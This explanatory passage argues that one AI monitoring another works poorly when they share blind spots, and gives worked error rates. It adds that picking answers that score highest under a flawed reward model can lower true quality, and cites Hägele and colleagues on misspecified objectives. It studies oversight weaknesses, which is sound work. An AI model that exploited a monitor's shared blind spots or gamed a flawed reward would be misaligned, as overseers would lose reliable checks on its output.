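Many companies use one AI system to monitor another, which works poorly if both make the same mistakes. Suppose a shared blind spot misleads both systems in 5% of cases, and each errs independently in 5% of the rest. The monitor then misses an error in about 5.2% of all cases. If longer reasoning cuts the monitor's independent error rate from 5% to 1%, that figure falls only to about 5.05%. Different models share many wrong answers, and Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become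 more capable. A better monitor would use information the first system lacks, or a check that doesn't depend on a similar network. The chess checks do this by using a simple rule about symmetry, which can find errors in a program that no human can beat.

More search also does not correct a mistaken objective. The chess engines that captured the queen and let Black build a fortress chose the line with the highest material score. Similarly, picking a language model's highest-scoring answer under a flawed reward model can eventually give answers of worse true quality as the number of candidates grows.

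Hägele and colleagues separate two sources of consistent error. A model may fail to do what its training rewarded, or the training may have rewarded something other than what its developers intended. They expect capable models to make fewer errors of the first kind, and worry that most of the remaining errors would then be of the second kind. Their tests can't measure this, because the tasks had well-defined right answers and little room for a mistaken objective.
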